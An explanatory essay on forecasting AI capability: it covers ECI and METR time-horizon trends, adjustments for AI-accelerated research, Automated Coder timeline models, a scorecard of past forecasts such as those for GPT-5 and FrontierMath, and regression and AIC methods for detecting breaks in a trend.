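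These ranges are probably still too narrow, because eight models are too few to show how large the occasional big miss can be. Epoch AI handles this more carefully by refitting the trend to 500 resampled versions of the index, then adding the scatter of models around each line, using a distribution that allows for more extreme misses than the usual bell curve. It forecasts a score of 170 for a record-setting model released on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval from 166.2 to 176.4. The interval extends further above the forecast than below it, so a surprise is likely to be larger if the model scores higher than expected.

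### Adjusting for known changes

A forecaster may know something about the next model that the trend does not reflect. A new data centre usually isn't a reason to raise the forecast, because developers were building data centres throughout the period that set the trend. An adjustment is justified only by a new kind of change, or one much larger than earlier changes of the same kind.

The most important candidate at the end of 2026 is the use of AI to speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR added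 that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Suppose Anthropic's next major model is four months away. The ordinary rate gives a gain of 4.7 points, and a doubled rate gives 9.3. A forecaster who puts a 30% probability on the doubled rate should expect a gain of about 6 points on average, with a longer upper tail. Doubling the rate outright would be a mistake, even for someone who fully trusts METR's estimate, because the 14-point trend is based partly on Anthropic's recent models and so already includes part of any speed-up.

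### METR's update of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues reported on 20 November 2026 that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which amounts to a tenfold rise each year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and growth from there to the latest figure of 27 hours would imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. But the two horizons were measured on different tasks, so this estimate can't replace METR's own fit. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

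Models still do less well on tasks that need judgment, but they have improved on these too. According to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and rated the models of a year ago "clearly below the bar". But forecasters can't turn these verbal grades into a rate of progress to multiply by the time between models. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

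Long tasks also make the trend harder to measure in practice. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will go from 27 hours to about 86 in half a year, or more than two working weeks. Timing two skilled people on each of 50 tasks of that length would take 8,600 hours of work, and by the time METR finished, the tasks might well be too short to measure the best models.

OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original suite. Naam tried to measure the gap at an 80% success rate. A conversion from ECI scores put the frontier horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons would be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

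Critics have suggested to Naam that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. If more than a fifth were, even a perfect model could not reach 80%. This objection weakens the claim about the level more than the claim about slow growth. Either way, METR's rate is the right one for forecasting METR's next result, but a poor guide to how long a job a company can safely hand over.

### Exponential or faster

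With exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. Some forecasters expect the time horizon to grow faster than that, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. If the first takes T months and each later one takes a fraction r of its predecessor, then *n* doublings take

T(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) months.

With T at 3.6 months and r at 0.9, that total cannot exceed 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite within three years. The table compares this projection with two exponential trends. All three start from 27 hours and use a working year of 2,000 hours.

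| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | 3.6 months at first, then 10% shorter each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon after 6 months | 49 hours | 86 hours | 90 hours |
| Time to reach one working year | 43 months | 22 months | 17 months |
| Time to reach ten working years | 67 months | 34 months | 23 months |
| Time to an infinite horizon | Never | Never | 36 months |

A model could conceivably have an infinite horizon, meaning that its chance of success would never fall below half, however long the task. People keep long projects on course by noticing and correcting mistakes, and for a model that learned to do this well, a two-year project might be little harder than a one-year project. If models are ever to match people on tasks of every length, the curve has to bend upwards at some point. It would also bend upwards if AI sped up AI research.

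Growth may slow because developers achieved part of the recent pace by scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base, which they can't do again. Past data can't show whether it will, because the fall in doubling times from about seven months to under four fits a single speed-up in 2024 and continuous acceleration equally well.

The scale may explain some of the apparent speed. Even at a steady rate of improvement, models would have quickly crossed the easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. But o3 already had a horizon of 92 minutes in April 2025, so that stretch can't explain the rapid growth since then.

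Lewis (2026) objects to the whole argument in *General capability*. To say that AI is improving exponentially, or that a model was a big leap, one needs a scale on which each unit is the same amount of "better", and Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI. The same progress has a different shape on each of the two main scales. Five ECI points correspond to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so a straight line of 14 ECI points a year is equivalent to an exponential curve in which the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. Lewis is right that the shape depends partly on the scale. But the objection doesn't apply to a forecast of the score itself, which only has to match what Epoch AI or METR later publishes.

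The dispute hardly affects forecasts for the next model, because after six months the two faster columns differ by 4 hours, far less than the margin of error. It does matter for forecasts several years out, such as when AI will be able to take over software engineering.

### Coding uplift and revenue

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has a model that forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version used the time horizon to estimate how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) this would take. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes that approach as serviceable but badly flawed. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether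 any finite one does, and differing views on faster-than-exponential growth lead to vastly different dates.

In August 2026 they added two other anchors. Their favourite is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so their simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. The time until an Automated Coder arrives is then

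d × log₂((U_target − 1) / (U_now − 1))

where d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a target of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The ratio is 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

The inputs are uncertain. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling time of two months for the part above 1. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the latest survey, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo uses 5 months because he also gives weight to other researchers who think progress is slower. A METR study measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks its figures are too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The table shows how many months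 after August 2026 the Automated Coder would arrive under different assumptions, with the target kept at 20.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (top of METR's range) | 23 | 33 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 15 | 21 |
| 4 (Anthropic survey) | 9 | 13 |

If employees always exaggerate the extra speed by the same factor, the doubling time is still right, but the starting point is too high and the predicted date is too early. A controlled trial without METR's recruitment problem would therefore improve the forecast a good deal.

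The other new anchor is revenue. Companies record it in their accounts, so it doesn't depend on engineers' estimates of their own speed, but it does depend on prices and chip supply. All three anchors give similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues find somewhat encouraging. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the three methods were independent, but the same people chose the inputs and knew roughly what the older method predicted.

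Their overall forecasts, which assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, still differed widely. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070.

Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. They calculate from it that AI is already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August they had estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of that scenario's pace. All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a system that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world, to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This is a large shift to base on one estimate. Dividing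 METR's low and high figures in the same proportion gives a speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4 times, and outsiders cannot see most of the evidence that would narrow the range.

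## How forecasts of new models have fared

Since early 2025, most forecasters have underestimated AI's test scores. They expected too much mostly when forecasting release dates, effects outside the laboratory, or scores in the weeks after a striking announcement. A few mistakes explain most of the misses, and forecasters could have caught them beforehand with simple arithmetic.

### Predictions about GPT-5

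Forecasts of GPT-5's release date were easy to score but poor. *‘GPT-5’ directory* lists a 2024 press report whose sources expected a "materially better" GPT-5 by the middle of that year. In January 2024, people on prediction markets gave a 76% chance that GPT-5 would come out before 2025. It came out in August 2025.

Marcus did better. He predicted that 2024 would bring no massive advance, and either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. GPT-5 did not come out that year, as he noted in *Review of past predictions*. But he missed o1, released that year, which was OpenAI's biggest step between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

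OpenAI's leaders mostly made claims that are hard to score. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and that AI agents might "materially change the output of companies" that year. On launch day he called GPT-5 a "major upgrade" and "very A.G.I.-like", according to Puck's *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), which described the model as more of an incremental update. "Major upgrade" fits the 24-point gain over GPT-4 better than the 3-point gain over o3, which it hardly fits. The claim about companies is easier to check, and so far the evidence is mostly against it. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work at the end of 2025, and finds no large effect on GDP or employment even by October 2026.

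Shortly before the launch, Marcus made seven predictions about GPT-5 in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*. It would still make foolish errors, reason unreliably and invent facts. Developers would not be able to connect it dependably to other software. It would not be AGI, it would not reliably follow human values, and scaling alone would not be enough to produce trustworthy AGI. Most of these predictions held up. The one about software is the hardest to judge, since GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to change code that other programs then run, which makes it useful for such work but not dependable.

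At the end of the essay, though, Marcus revealed that he had copied nearly every word from one he wrote about GPT-4 in December 2022, replacing the 4 with a 5. Predictions that fit both models can't be used to judge how far apart the two are. Marcus addressed the size of the gain only in his opening remarks, where he said that GPT-5 would "totally eclipse" GPT-4 and that minds would be blown. The test scores support the first prediction, but much of the press was disappointed.

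### Greenblatt's update

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had thought that scaling up reinforcement learning might make progress in 2025 exceptionally fast, with a time horizon of perhaps eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. In August, he concluded that the very large jumps had not come, although the doubling time had shortened to about 135 days. He suspected that o3 had given a one-time boost and that progress since then had been closer to the historical average.

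Greenblatt therefore forecast a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years. He also lowered from 25% to 15% his probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. When a reader asked whether he was making too much of a single model, he replied on the blog of Redwood Research (2025) that GPT-5 was not the main reason for the update and had only prompted him to write it up.

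Greenblatt was right about the missing jump, but the forecast he drew from it was too slow. On METR's revised tasks, GPT-5's time horizon was 3 hours 34 minutes. Doubling every 170 days, as he forecast, would have raised that to about 7.5 hours by February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out with a measured horizon of about 12 hours. That is a single noisy measurement, but by November METR put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Greenblatt had calculated that the doubling time would have to average 96 days for models to reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks by the start of 2028, and had given that a chance of about 25%. The latest rate is much closer to 96 days than to 170.

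### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest collected forecasts for the coming year from 421 people. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened. The starting scores here include o3's scores where OpenAI had announced them.

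| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
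| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Forecasters predicted benchmark scores well overall, but were far off on Cybench. Some didn't extrapolate its trend at all, and many thought developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

The revenue question started from an outdated figure. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even from that figure, the more optimistic forecasters might have predicted only a tripling, to $19 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold.

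Other forecasts of the FrontierMath score changed a lot in response to news. In December 2024, when the best score was 2%, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, the benchmark's lead mathematician concluded from this that o3 would easily win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The post argues that this was an overreaction, since the much smaller o3-mini scored 20%. Early in 2025, the median of 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024) was 66%, 25 points too high.

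By late October, after GPT-5 had come out, forecasters had turned pessimistic. Traders in a Manifold market on the same question gave a 57% chance that the year's best score would be 35% or less. They gave only a 9% chance that it would fall between 40% and 45%, which it did. In January, Manifold traders had given an 89% chance of a score above 30%, which proved correct.

When the best single run was at 29%, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once across all models and attempts, so there was clearly room for scores to rise above 35%.

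### Forecasts for 2026

In January, Cotra started from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of about five hours and gave a median forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 came two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of about 12 hours. By February, the frontier had covered over half the distance to Cotra's median, measured in doublings. In March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours by December.

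It may never be clear which forecast was better. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the January forecast's median and well inside its range of 15 to 40 hours, but it comes from harder tasks, on which a given model would presumably have a shorter horizon. The old tasks can't resolve the question because they are now too easy for the best models.

Cotra also forecast ten concrete achievements that don't depend on METR's tasks. Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five in 2026 and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones, so if those probabilities were accurate, about five of the ten should happen by the end of December. In mid-August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) counted three of the easier ones as achieved or probably achieved: finishing a Pokémon game, solving the hardest problem at the year's Mathematical Olympiad, and producing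 a simple visual novel. A harder one, writing a publishable mathematics paper, was arguable, because AI had found the results but might not be able to explain them well enough.

No AI had organised a wedding for 100 guests, and there was no clear example of one organising a child's birthday party. Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, with mathematics far ahead and logistics roughly on schedule. Reaching three or four of an expected five milestones with over four months left is a fairly good record. Some people whose views Cotra respects had said in January that the list was probably too optimistic.

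The Forecasting Research Institute runs a much larger exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, give the forecasts from its first surveys. In mid-2025, when the best FrontierMath score on record was 19%, the medians were:

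| Date | Experts | Public | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 31% | 27% | 40.7% |
| End of 2027 | 55% | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| End of 2030 | 75% | 50% | |

Superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts'. The forecasts for 2025 were moderately off, since the typical expert had given a one-in-four chance of more than 41%. Those for later dates were much further off. The typical expert gave a one-in-four chance of passing 93% by the end of 2030, but Todd reports that AI reached 94% more than four years before then.

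The 94% probably overstates a little how far off the forecasts were. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. LEAP's rules call for the original problems, on which even a perfect model would lose marks wherever the official answer was wrong.

Todd was on the panel and forecast 32%, then 97% for 2030. In his review, Todd writes that the 32% was for the end of 2026, but the score had already reached 40% a year before then. However, Murphy and colleagues list only the first days of 2026, 2028 and 2031 as dates for the question. If Todd's 32% was for the first of these, it was about 9 points too low and almost the same as the median expert's forecast.

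### Which groups came closest

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, that experts did better but still expected too little, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The panel's data clearly show that the public was furthest off, but they put superforecasters level with experts on FrontierMath and ahead of them elsewhere. Asked in spring 2026 when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

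An older tournament supports the same conclusion. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. Superforecasters have also underestimated how quickly AI would catch up with them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that in early 2026 their median forecast was that AI would beat them on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting, by 2028. By July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) found the best systems roughly level with them.

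Even experts underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 published AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an open problem as important as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions with a million-dollar prize each. The median answer was about 2054. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to do so by 2040. Todd gave it 7% by December 2027. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven, in September 2026, and in October OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* released results on a broad range of other problems. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few to predict anything like this, in a forecast that Marcus had called "pure fantasy".

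Company leaders tended to predict dates for AGI, which are harder to score than predictions of test results. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) lists Elon Musk's date as the end of 2026. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its definition requires AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* tries to make the term testable. At the end of August 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark still thought things were "pretty well on track", according to *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*.

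With weeks left in 2026, models have exceeded that standard in parts of mathematics, but the best of them still fall short of what Epoch AI expects of an ordinary employee. Musk's date looks wrong, and Anthropic's looks too early. Todd suggests that what leaders promise within six months tends to arrive in six to 18 months. This correction is useful, but he worked it out after seeing the results, and the longest delay it allows is three times the shortest.

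*AI 2027* did well for a scenario that many readers considered extreme. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. In August, its authors estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event it places 20 months after its publication in April 2025 would happen after 22 to 29 months. Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts, but there are two reasons to discount its success somewhat. The scenario described the course of events its authors thought most likely, while their median dates were later, so it has turned out closer to the truth than those medians would have led a reader to expect. Its most dramatic events are also still to come.

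One widely quoted comparison between experts and company leaders deserves less trust. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) pointed out that the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose that description in 2030. A respondent could answer 23% while thinking rapid progress very unlikely, if they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose it. The institute later revised its report.

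### Spotting the errors in advance

Forecasters often return to an old trend without noticing. They can catch this by calculating the growth rate their forecast implies. In April 2026, LEAP asked for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year, from a baseline of 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The experts' median implies growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months, or a doubling about every seven months. That is close to the average rate since 2019 and far slower than the recent trend. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

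A doubling time of four months would have given about 6.4 hours, and Todd's forecast of 6 seems on track. The experts' date of 2030 for eight-hour tasks was slower still. Even at the seven-month rate, growth from 1.5 hours would reach eight hours in about 17 months, in the autumn of 2027. Anyone who forecasts a return to the old rate should be able to say what will cause it. Todd admits that in early 2025 he often settled halfway between the two trends because he couldn't tell whether the faster one would last. That was reasonable with a few months of data, but much less so a year later.

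Todd also made a different mistake, which was to treat equal gains in percentage points as equal progress. He had counted a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%, but a rise from 10% to 20% is closer, because it also roughly doubles the odds of success. On FrontierMath, leaving aside the score OpenAI announced for o3, the best result rose from 2% to 40.7% in about a year. Adding percentage points at that rate gives 68% by mid-September 2026, while raising the logarithm of the odds at a constant rate gives 89%, much nearer to the 94% reported.

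But using the logarithm doesn't correct for a badly chosen period. Starting from the April 2025 figure of 19%, the two methods give 62% and 67%, both far too low. It helps to do the calculation both ways from more than one starting date, and to widen the range if the answers disagree.

GPT-5 improved on o3 by about as much as OpenAI's earlier pace implied for a gap of less than four months, so the belief that it showed a slowdown would have been the easiest error to avoid. In August 2025, Newport's *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This* contrasted GPT-5 with the leaps that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had brought. A forecaster who writes down the expected gain before a launch, along with the score that would count as a real disappointment, is much less likely to mistake a short gap between releases for the end of a trend. The same note would have helped after o3's FrontierMath result, when it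 was tempting to extrapolate from one striking score.

Before forecasting a score, it also helps to estimate the highest score a much better model could get. The 88% forecast for SWE-bench Verified was higher than the 87% of problems that all models combined had ever solved in Epoch AI's own runs, and some people forecast RE-Bench scores above the theoretical maximum of about 1.8. Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in METR's old task set at least once, so those tasks were of little use for measuring how much better its successors were.

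Small tests are nearly as misleading as saturated ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast a score of 14% for 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than forecast. A commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. Earlier models had together solved three of them, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Todd gives the score at the end of 2025 as 53%, which would be three more problems on a set of that size.

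## Testing whether a gain breaks the trend

A surprising score is hard to interpret on the day it comes out. Some forecasters took o3's FrontierMath result as the start of a period of faster progress, and much of the press took GPT-5 as a sign that progress was slowing. Both groups were guessing at a trend from its latest point. Trends with different shapes can produce the same surprising score, and they imply different forecasts for the next model.

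### Four patterns that look alike

In a one-off jump, the score immediately rises by more than the trend predicts, and progress then continues at the old rate. A change of slope means that progress is faster from then on, even if the score doesn't jump at first.

A longer gap between releases also produces a large step on a chart, even when the pace of progress hasn't changed, as with the 24 ECI points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Dividing the gain by the time between releases usually reveals this. It doesn't help if a developer has held back a finished model, because the chart dates each model by its public release rather than its completion.

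Changing the test can make a trend jump or steepen even if no model has changed. METR's *February 2026 progress report* explains that METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. Switching to a set with more long tasks raised GPT-5's measured time horizon by over half. To check for this effect, evaluators can score a good number of older models on both versions and see whether their results change too.

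### One equation for jumps and slopes

Once the gap and the instrument are ruled out, a single regression can separate a jump from a change of slope:

y = a + bt + c·max(0, t−τ) + d·1[t≥τ]

Here y is the top score, t is the date in years and τ is the date of the suspected break. Before the break, max(0, t−τ) is zero, and afterwards it equals the number of years since the break. The term 1[t≥τ] is 0 before the break and 1 from then on. The old rate of progress is b, c is how many points a year the break added to that rate, and d is how many points it added at once. If only c is zero, the break is a pure jump. If only d is zero, it is a pure change of slope, and if both are zero, the trend is unbroken.

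Suppose the old rate is 8 points a year. The table compares a jump of 5 points with a rise in the rate to 15 points a year.

| Points gained since the break | After 3 months | After 9 months | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| Jump (d = 5, c = 0) | 7 | 11 | 21 |
| Change of slope (d = 0, c = 7) | 4 | 11 | 30 |

After nine months, the two kinds of break give the same score, so an analyst who looked only at the latest model could not tell them apart. Their earlier scores differ, and after two years the gap is 9 points and growing.

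### Measuring a jump in years

In *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures a jump by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. In its example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in 5 years, or a discontinuity of 95 years. Because the 5 years are subtracted, a long gap followed by an ordinary catch-up to the old trend doesn't count as a discontinuity.

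AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is worth at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it is worth at least a hundred. It calls a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it. After one surprising point, AI Impacts keeps using the old rate, and it generally accepts a new, faster trend only at the third point.

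AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends. Twenty had at least one substantial discontinuity, and 15 had a large one. Only ten events produced discontinuities that were both large and robust. Nuclear weapons raised the energy released per weight of explosive by the equivalent of about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable raised the speed of a short message by the equivalent of 2,085 years. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these frequencies are best read as a loose upper limit for trends in general. Even in this sample, only 1.4% of new data points were large, robust discontinuities.

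In some cases, the size of a jump depends heavily on the choice of trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they were already growing faster. The rate of progress can also change with or without a jump. In 1987 a new material raised the highest temperature for superconductivity by 140 years' worth of progress, and the rate then rose from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year. AI Impacts found no jump worth ten years of progress in land speed records when it treated them as one straight line, but the rate rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year around the arrival of jet-propelled cars.

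### Whether ten years is the right threshold

Requiring a jump worth ten years of progress is far too strict a test for language models. At the ECI's rate before 2024, about 8.3 points a year, such a jump would be 83 points, but GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 are only 36 points apart. If the time horizon doubled every seven months for ten years, GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes would grow by a factor of about 145,000, to around 165 working years. No plausible release could pass such a test, so failing it is not informative.

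The same problem affects the AI cases in the survey. AI Impacts found no ten-year discontinuity from AlexNet, the 2012 program that began the modern boom in neural networks, but had only two years of earlier contest results for comparison. It also found none in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. The chess result is better evidence of smooth progress because the series is long, though a jump equal to five years of progress would not have counted as a discontinuity.

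The method works well when it measures gains in months. In the scores that Epoch AI used for its analysis of data up to December 2025, o1 scored 142.3, compared with 136.4 for the previous record-holder, o1-mini, just over three months earlier. At the earlier rate of 8.3 points a year, that gain equalled a little over eight months of progress, so the discontinuity was about five months. Measuring the earlier rate only from GPT-4 onwards gives 7.1 points a year and a discontinuity of about seven months. The gain was also the largest in points of any record-holder in 2024 and 2025. By the same calculation, GPT-5 was not a jump, because it was about a month behind the faster trend that began in 2024, which is well within the margin of error.

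A more useful threshold would be a gain equal to six months or a year of earlier progress and larger than the usual scatter of models around the trend line. By this test, o1 is borderline.

### Epoch AI's search for a break

Epoch AI looked for a change of slope across the whole frontier. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, it kept the 17 that set a new record. For each of 5,000 possible break dates, it fitted two straight lines that met at the break, and it chose the date with the smallest total squared error. These lines follow the equation above with d set to zero.

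The best date for a break in the trend was 8 April 2024. The top score rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons found a 40% speed-up in October 2024.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the comparison has to charge for the extra flexibility. Epoch AI used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), where lower is better:

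AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k

Here n is the number of points, RSS is the sum of the squared errors and k is the number of quantities fitted. The two-line fit has four such quantities (a starting level, two slopes and a date) and an RSS of about 138, so its AIC is 17 × ln(138/17) + 8, or 43.6. The single line has only two, but it fits worse and its AIC is 48.8. Half the difference, as a power of e, gives the relative support for the better model:

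e^((48.8 − 43.6)/2) = e^2.6 ≈ 13.5

Someone who had thought a break and no break equally likely would now put the odds at about 13 to 1 in favor of a break. That is fairly strong evidence, but the figure depends heavily on the penalty for extra parameters. A stricter criterion, with a larger penalty for each one, lowers the ratio from 13.5 to 5.7. The standard small-sample correction to the AIC lowers it to about 4.

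Epoch AI also randomly resampled the data 2,000 times. The two-line fit had the better AIC in 90% of the resamples. The 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for its date was March 2023 to August 2024. So progress very probably got faster, but these data can't establish whether it became a third faster or three times as fast.

The interval for the date ends just before OpenAI released o1-preview, in September 2024, which is awkward for the idea that reasoning models caused the speed-up. The likely reason is that Epoch AI required the two lines to meet. If the truth was a jump followed by a steeper line, the steeper line has to run backwards in time to reach the lower one, and the estimated break comes too early. Fitting the full equation to the same 17 scores, with the break fixed at the release of o1-preview, shows how much this matters:

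| Fit | Rate before (points a year) | Rate after | Jump (points) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 10.9 | 10.9 | None | About 240 |
| Jump only, September 2024 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 6.8 | About 170 |
| Change of slope only, April 2024 (Epoch AI) | 8.3 | 15.5 | None | About 138 |
| Jump and change of slope, September 2024 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 4.1 | About 136 |

The last two rows fit equally well. The estimated jump of 4.1 points has a standard error of about 3, so it could easily be zero. The estimate also depends on a few early models with very uncertain scores. Without the four models from before 2023, the old rate falls to about 3 points a year and the jump grows to about 7. The December data are good evidence of a break, but we can't tell from them what kind of break it was.

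False alarms are another reason for caution. Ho and colleagues tested a similar method on artificial data, where they knew whether progress had sped up. With moderate noise and many models, the method detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months. When there was no speed-up, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. Even if it never missed a real speed-up, an alarm would therefore multiply the odds that one had occurred by only about 2.6. On real data, they found a speed-up of 1.95 times in spring 2024, just under the twofold threshold they had set for an alarm.

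### Four metrics and eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with a harder test. It used four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date.

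This time, Epoch AI tested the curves on scores they had not been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured the curve's error on models from the following six months, added one more data point and repeated the process. A curve that matches the past by accident usually does badly on such a test. Epoch AI also ran the analysis with daily values filled in between records, so that a busier release schedule would not look like faster progress, and the main conclusions held.

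Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of a speed-up. Across those three, the best predictor used separate lines for reasoning models and the rest. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. In the equation, both c and d were above zero.

This is the best evidence so far on the type of break, but it has weaknesses. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual metrics, so the growth rate remains uncertain. Epoch AI also knew from the outset which change in training to look for, while a forecaster in the summer of 2024 did not. And developers made several changes within a few months of each other: more reinforcement learning, letting models write out their reasoning, and more computing power for each answer. The split between the two lines can't show which of these mattered most.

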